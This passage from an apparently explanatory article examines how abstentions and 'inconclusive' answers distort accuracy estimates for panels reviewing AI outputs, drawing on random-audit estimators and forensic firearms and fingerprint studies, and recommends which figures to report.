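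One option is random encouragement, in which the form asks the reviewer, on a random set of cases, to answer unless completely stuck. Suppose this raises coverage from 60% to 80% and lowers selective accuracy from 95% to 89%. Per 100 cases, the reviewer now gives 20 more verdicts and gets about 14 of them right, so accuracy on the added cases is about 71%. The last 20 cases still have no verdicts, so accuracy over all 100 could be anywhere from 71% to 91%. A Heckman-type model estimates accuracy on those 20 cases by extrapolating, usually on the assumption that the hidden influences on answering and accuracy follow a joint normal distribution. If that assumption is wrong, so is the estimate, and the verdicts that could reveal the error are missing. Encouragement can also fail if it makes reviewers hurry.

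### Random checks

Requiring verdicts from a random sample of abstainers needs fewer assumptions. In the example, the developer draws 100 of the 400 abstentions, insists on an answer and finds that 62 are right. About 248 of the 400 would then have been right, which brings the total to 818 of 1,000. The sampled reviewers must answer, however. If 20 of the 100 still refuse, their unknown verdicts widen the range by 8 points. Forced answers must also resemble those the reviewers would have given on a form without a skip button, which is doubtful if they resent the request and click at random.

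A developer can also have an expert check a random sample of undecided cases. This helps estimate how many of the outputs were unsafe, but not how the reviewers would have voted. If an expert checks 80 of 400 undecided outputs and finds 20 unsafe, about 100 of the 400 are probably unsafe, with a 95% interval of roughly 65 to 135. This estimate assumes that the expert is right and gives a verdict on every sampled case.

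Ameur and colleagues combine random checks with predictions for all the cases:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i + \frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}\,(Y_i - m_i)\right].$$

Here $m_i$ is the predicted probability that an agent succeeded on task $i$, $R_i$ is 1 if a person checked the task and 0 if not, $\varphi_i$ is the probability of a check, and $Y_i$ is the person's finding. If a person checks one task in ten, each gap between prediction and finding is counted ten times to account for the unchecked tasks. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, provided that tasks are selected for checking at random and each has a known probability of selection above zero.

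In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, correcting an AI judge's scores with the same pair of error rates for every agent gave estimated success rates that were off by up to 24.5 percentage points, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Random checks kept the average error for every agent below 0.3 points. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports that a related method stayed valid when the AI judges were biased, and when the correlation between their errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82. Bad judges only make the estimate less precise for the same number of checks.

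Developers often look at audit results as they arrive and stop when the answer seems clear. This makes ordinary 95% intervals unreliable. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, ordinary intervals recalculated after every task contained the true value throughout in 53.5% of runs, compared with 99.5% for wider intervals designed for repeated looks.

Simple random checks can waste effort when important mistakes are rare. In an example from *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), 13% of postings have the feature of interest and an AI labeller misses 55% of those, so a random sample of 250 postings contains only about 18 misses. The paper recommends sampling flagged and unflagged items separately and reading more of the unflagged items where misses are likely. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses a model's confidence to choose which of its labels people check. On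 four labelling tasks, its best method often saved nearly as much effort as an ideal one. Confident verdicts still need some chance of being checked, or the estimate will leave out confident mistakes.

### The forensic "inconclusive"

Forensic firearms examiners have argued for years about how to count abstentions. They compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them. An examiner can answer "identification" (same gun), "elimination" (different guns) or "inconclusive". Inconclusive answers are graded A if the marks lean towards the same gun, B if they lean neither way and C if they lean towards different guns.

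The largest recent test is *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), from the FBI Laboratory. In 8,640 comparisons by 173 volunteers, where the researchers knew the answer, false identifications were below 1%. But about 65% of answers were inconclusive when the bullets came from different guns. *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) recalculated the error rates under different ways of counting these answers.

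| Comparison | Inconclusives left out | Counted as correct | Counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, different guns | 2.0% | 0.7% | 66.2% |
| Bullets, same gun | 3.7% | 2.9% | 23.4% |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 1.9% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 2.3% | 1.8% | 25.6% |

The last two columns are worst-case bounds. The published rates follow the "counted as correct" column, which is the lower bound. Dorfman and Valliant argue that examiners who know they are being tested may choose "inconclusive" where they would make an identification in casework, so the low figures can't establish how often casework goes wrong. They don't claim that the upper figures are the true error rates. They also point out that 32% of the 256 examiners who received materials returned no results, and another 32% left before finishing all six rounds. The study attributed this largely to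 busy schedules, but nobody knows whether those who left were less accurate.

Some examiners saw the same bullets twice without being told. Dorfman and Valliant (2022), in *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study*, report that these examiners changed their answer 21% of the time for bullets from the same gun and 35% of the time for bullets from different guns. When the three grades of "inconclusive" were counted as one answer, the figures were still about 16% to 17%.

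These repeats provide some evidence about the missing verdicts. For bullets from different guns, there were 263 pairs of answers in which the examiner was inconclusive once and definite the other time. In 17 of these pairs (6.5%), the definite answer was a false identification. When examiners were definite both times, about 1% of their answers were false identifications. Borderline cases therefore seem more likely than clear ones to lead to false identifications, but at a rate far below the 66% upper bound. In another 1,026 pairs, the examiner was inconclusive both times, so the repeats don't show what a forced answer would have been.

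Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, try to separate abstentions caused by the examiner from those caused by the item. If two of eight examiners answer "inconclusive" to everything and the others never do, the cause is the examiners. If everyone is inconclusive about the same item, the cause is the item. They measure how much the inconclusive rate varies between examiners, $\sigma^2_{\text{examiner}}$, and between items, $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$, and assign to the examiners the share

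$$r = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{examiner}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{examiner}} + \sigma^2_{\text{item}}}.$$

In a fingerprint study, the share of inconclusives attributed to examiners was 6.5% for prints from the same finger and 15.5% for prints from different fingers. For bullets from different guns, it was 74% among examiners who sometimes made eliminations based on fine marks. After adjusting for which items each examiner saw, Luby and Kadane count the examiners' share of inconclusives as failures. The failure rate is then 4.2% for prints from different fingers, compared with a reported error rate of 0.1%, and 50.7% for the bullets, compared with 0.8%. Variation between examiners doesn't necessarily reflect a lack of skill, because some laboratories forbid eliminations based on fine marks alone and their examiners may be following policy. Examiners who made no such eliminations had an error rate on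 different-gun bullets of 0.4% when inconclusives were counted as correct and 100% when they were left out, because their only definite answers were mistakes.

Estimated error rates can change even more when examiners also leave items blank. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, reanalysed a palm-print study in which 226 examiners had 4,972 comparisons of prints from different people. The examiners gave usable responses, including inconclusives, to 2,560 of these and made 12 false identifications, a rate of 0.5%. A selection model that lets the chance of responding depend on whether the answer would have been wrong gave an estimated error rate of 8.4%, or 28.4% when inconclusives were also treated as missing.

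The 28.4% figure implies that the examiners would have been wrong on about 44% of the comparisons they didn't decide. In the fitted model, they respond to fewer than one in a hundred of the comparisons they would get wrong, so they would have to be remarkably good at recognizing when they would be wrong. Khan and Carriquiry say that the data barely determine the model and that more information about items and examiners would probably lower the estimates. The results are best read as showing that the published rate depends on an assumption nobody has checked.

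Monson and colleagues argue that an inconclusive answer can't be an error, because it makes no claim about which gun fired a bullet, and that it prevents bad identifications when the marks are poor. They chose guns and steel ammunition that leave difficult marks, so inconclusives may be more frequent in their study than in casework. They also doubt that agreement among examiners can show which inconclusives were justified. In a palm-print study, 45 identifications contradicted a consensus that the prints didn't match, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases.

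Blind tests at a Houston laboratory support part of this defence. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes mock cases that the laboratory slipped into its examiners' ordinary work. None of the 570 determinations was unsatisfactory, but examiners answered "inconclusive" on 40.3% of comparisons that had a definite answer. They didn't know they were being tested, so fear of failing a test can't explain those answers. This was one laboratory evaluating its own staff, so examiners elsewhere may behave differently.

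In *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, a 2024 paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Swofford, Lund and colleagues propose a way to resolve the dispute. They agree that an inconclusive answer is neither right nor wrong, but they reject error rates as the main measure of a method, because an examiner who always answers "inconclusive" makes no errors but is useless. They recommend publishing a table of how often each of the three answers occurs for same-source and different-source items. This is also the best solution for AI judges, because a developer can calculate any of the disputed rates from the table but can't reconstruct the table from two error rates.

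### Rules that limit the effect

A quorum, or minimum number of votes, stops a few reviewers from deciding for everyone. How useful it is depends on who abstains. The table shows results for the earlier panel of six careful reviewers, who vote on 30% of cases, and three misled reviewers, who vote on 90%.

| Rule | Right decision | Wrong decision | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | 22% | 61% | 17% |
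| Majority, with at least five votes | 15% | 28% | 57% |
| At least five votes for the same verdict | 2% | 4% | 94% |
| All nine must vote | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The quorum of five halves the number of wrong decisions by deciding fewer cases, but most of its decisions are still wrong. It can also give a dissenter a reason to abstain. If four reviewers have voted "safe", a fifth who votes "unsafe" completes the quorum and makes "safe" win. Requiring five votes for the same verdict removes this problem and ensures that the abstainers couldn't have reversed the result, but the panel then hardly ever decides. Requiring agreement between opposed groups also reduces the number of cases decided, as Community Notes shows.

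Random assignment prevents partisans from seeking out the cases they care about and stops anyone from leaving all the hard ones to others. In Bennett's quizzes, though, assigned answers were less accurate than volunteered ones, because people knew their strengths. Reviewers can also still abstain on the cases they are assigned. The firearms examiners received their bullets from the researchers and answered "inconclusive" about half the time.

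A form can instead require every reviewer to choose a side and state a confidence. In the table above, requiring all nine to vote raises the share of right decisions from 22% to 60%. The firearms data show how informative such leanings can be. Examiners leaned towards "different guns" on 26.2% of the different-gun bullets and 2.6% of the same-gun bullets, so this leaning was strong evidence of different guns, about ten to one. But they leaned towards "same gun" on 9.4% of the different-gun bullets and 9.0% of the same-gun bullets, so that leaning was worthless as evidence. For cartridge cases, the "same gun" leaning favoured the same gun by about two to one.

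A developer should therefore use checked cases to learn how often each kind of leaning is right before counting it. Leanings may also be less stable than abstentions. In Dorfman and Valliant's source, examiners contradicted themselves on 28.7% of repeated different-gun comparisons when leanings counted as definite answers, compared with 16.4% when all inconclusives counted as one answer. Requiring leanings also takes more of the reviewers' time, and guesses from reviewers who have no idea will add noise.

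Weighting reviewers by their checked past accuracy reduces the influence of those who are often wrong, however sure they feel. This could be effective if a few people make most of the mistakes. In the firearms study, 10 of the 173 examiners made all 20 false identifications of bullets. Finding such people in advance takes a lot of checking, because an examiner who wrongly matches bullets from different guns 5% of the time has a 46% chance of making no mistakes in 15 such comparisons.

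Checks of a reviewer's accuracy should cover randomly chosen cases, including some the reviewer skipped, because otherwise a reviewer can build a good record by judging only easy ones. The checks should also include misleading outputs.

A panel can also treat an abstention as evidence about the case, but the direction of that evidence differs between fields. In the data that Luby and Kadane used, examiners failed to reach a conclusion on 66% of different-gun bullets and 22% of same-gun bullets, so an undecided answer tripled the odds that the guns were different. With fingerprints, undecided answers were 2.2 times as common for prints from the same finger as for prints from different fingers. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, also found that inconclusive answers pointed towards different guns, and argue that prosecutors should disclose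 them because they may help the defence. Rosenblum, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Misuse of statistical method results in highly biased interpretation of forensic evidence*, dispute that study's statistics.

An AI developer would have to measure the direction of the effect for each type of output, using cases with known answers. Abstentions are more informative when they cluster on particular cases, as with the fingerprints, than when a few reviewers abstain on everything. *A call for open science in forensics* similarly notes that examiners' personal thresholds for "inconclusive" affect their measured accuracy. If abstentions count as a warning, a reviewer who wants to block an output can also do so by abstaining, without giving a verdict that a later check could prove wrong.

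If the developer escalates undecided cases to another reviewer, asking for volunteers or picking whoever feels surest repeats the original selection. A reviewer drawn at random from the panel of nine and required to answer would be right 53% of the time, whereas only 40% of the votes cast voluntarily are right. A random draw from a better-qualified pool would do better still. The new reviewer should not see the earlier verdicts or arguments, because what persuaded the earlier reviewers could persuade the new one too.

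No published experiment appears to have compared random and confidence-based escalation on the same panel. Escalation mainly requires expert time, and more of it as the number of undecided cases grows. Some decided cases also need to go to the random reviewer, because confident mistakes never trigger escalation. These checks are still needed when new cases differ from the calibration data, even if the accepted verdicts come with a guaranteed error rate.

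### Figures to report

Lee and colleagues removed "N/A" answers from their AI judges' scores but published the share of such answers separately. On one group of tests, it was close to half for two of the judges, which the scores alone would have hidden. A report of panel results should give:

- The number of each verdict, of explicit abstentions and of lost or empty replies, shown separately for outputs whose correct answer was "safe" and "unsafe", where the developer knows it.
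- Coverage and selective accuracy together, for the panel, for each reviewer and for each important type of case.
- The worst-case range for accuracy on all cases.
- How many votes each decision received, and the share of decisions in which the abstainers could have reversed the result.
- The treatment of ties, abstentions and missing replies, with the main result recalculated under at least one other treatment.
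- How many abstentions and decided cases the developer checked, how chance selected them, how many checks produced no answer, and the resulting estimate with its margin of error.
- Each reviewer's reply to each case, with names removed. Luby and Kadane could separate difficult items from hesitant examiners only because two studies had published their data in this form, and most forensic studies have not.
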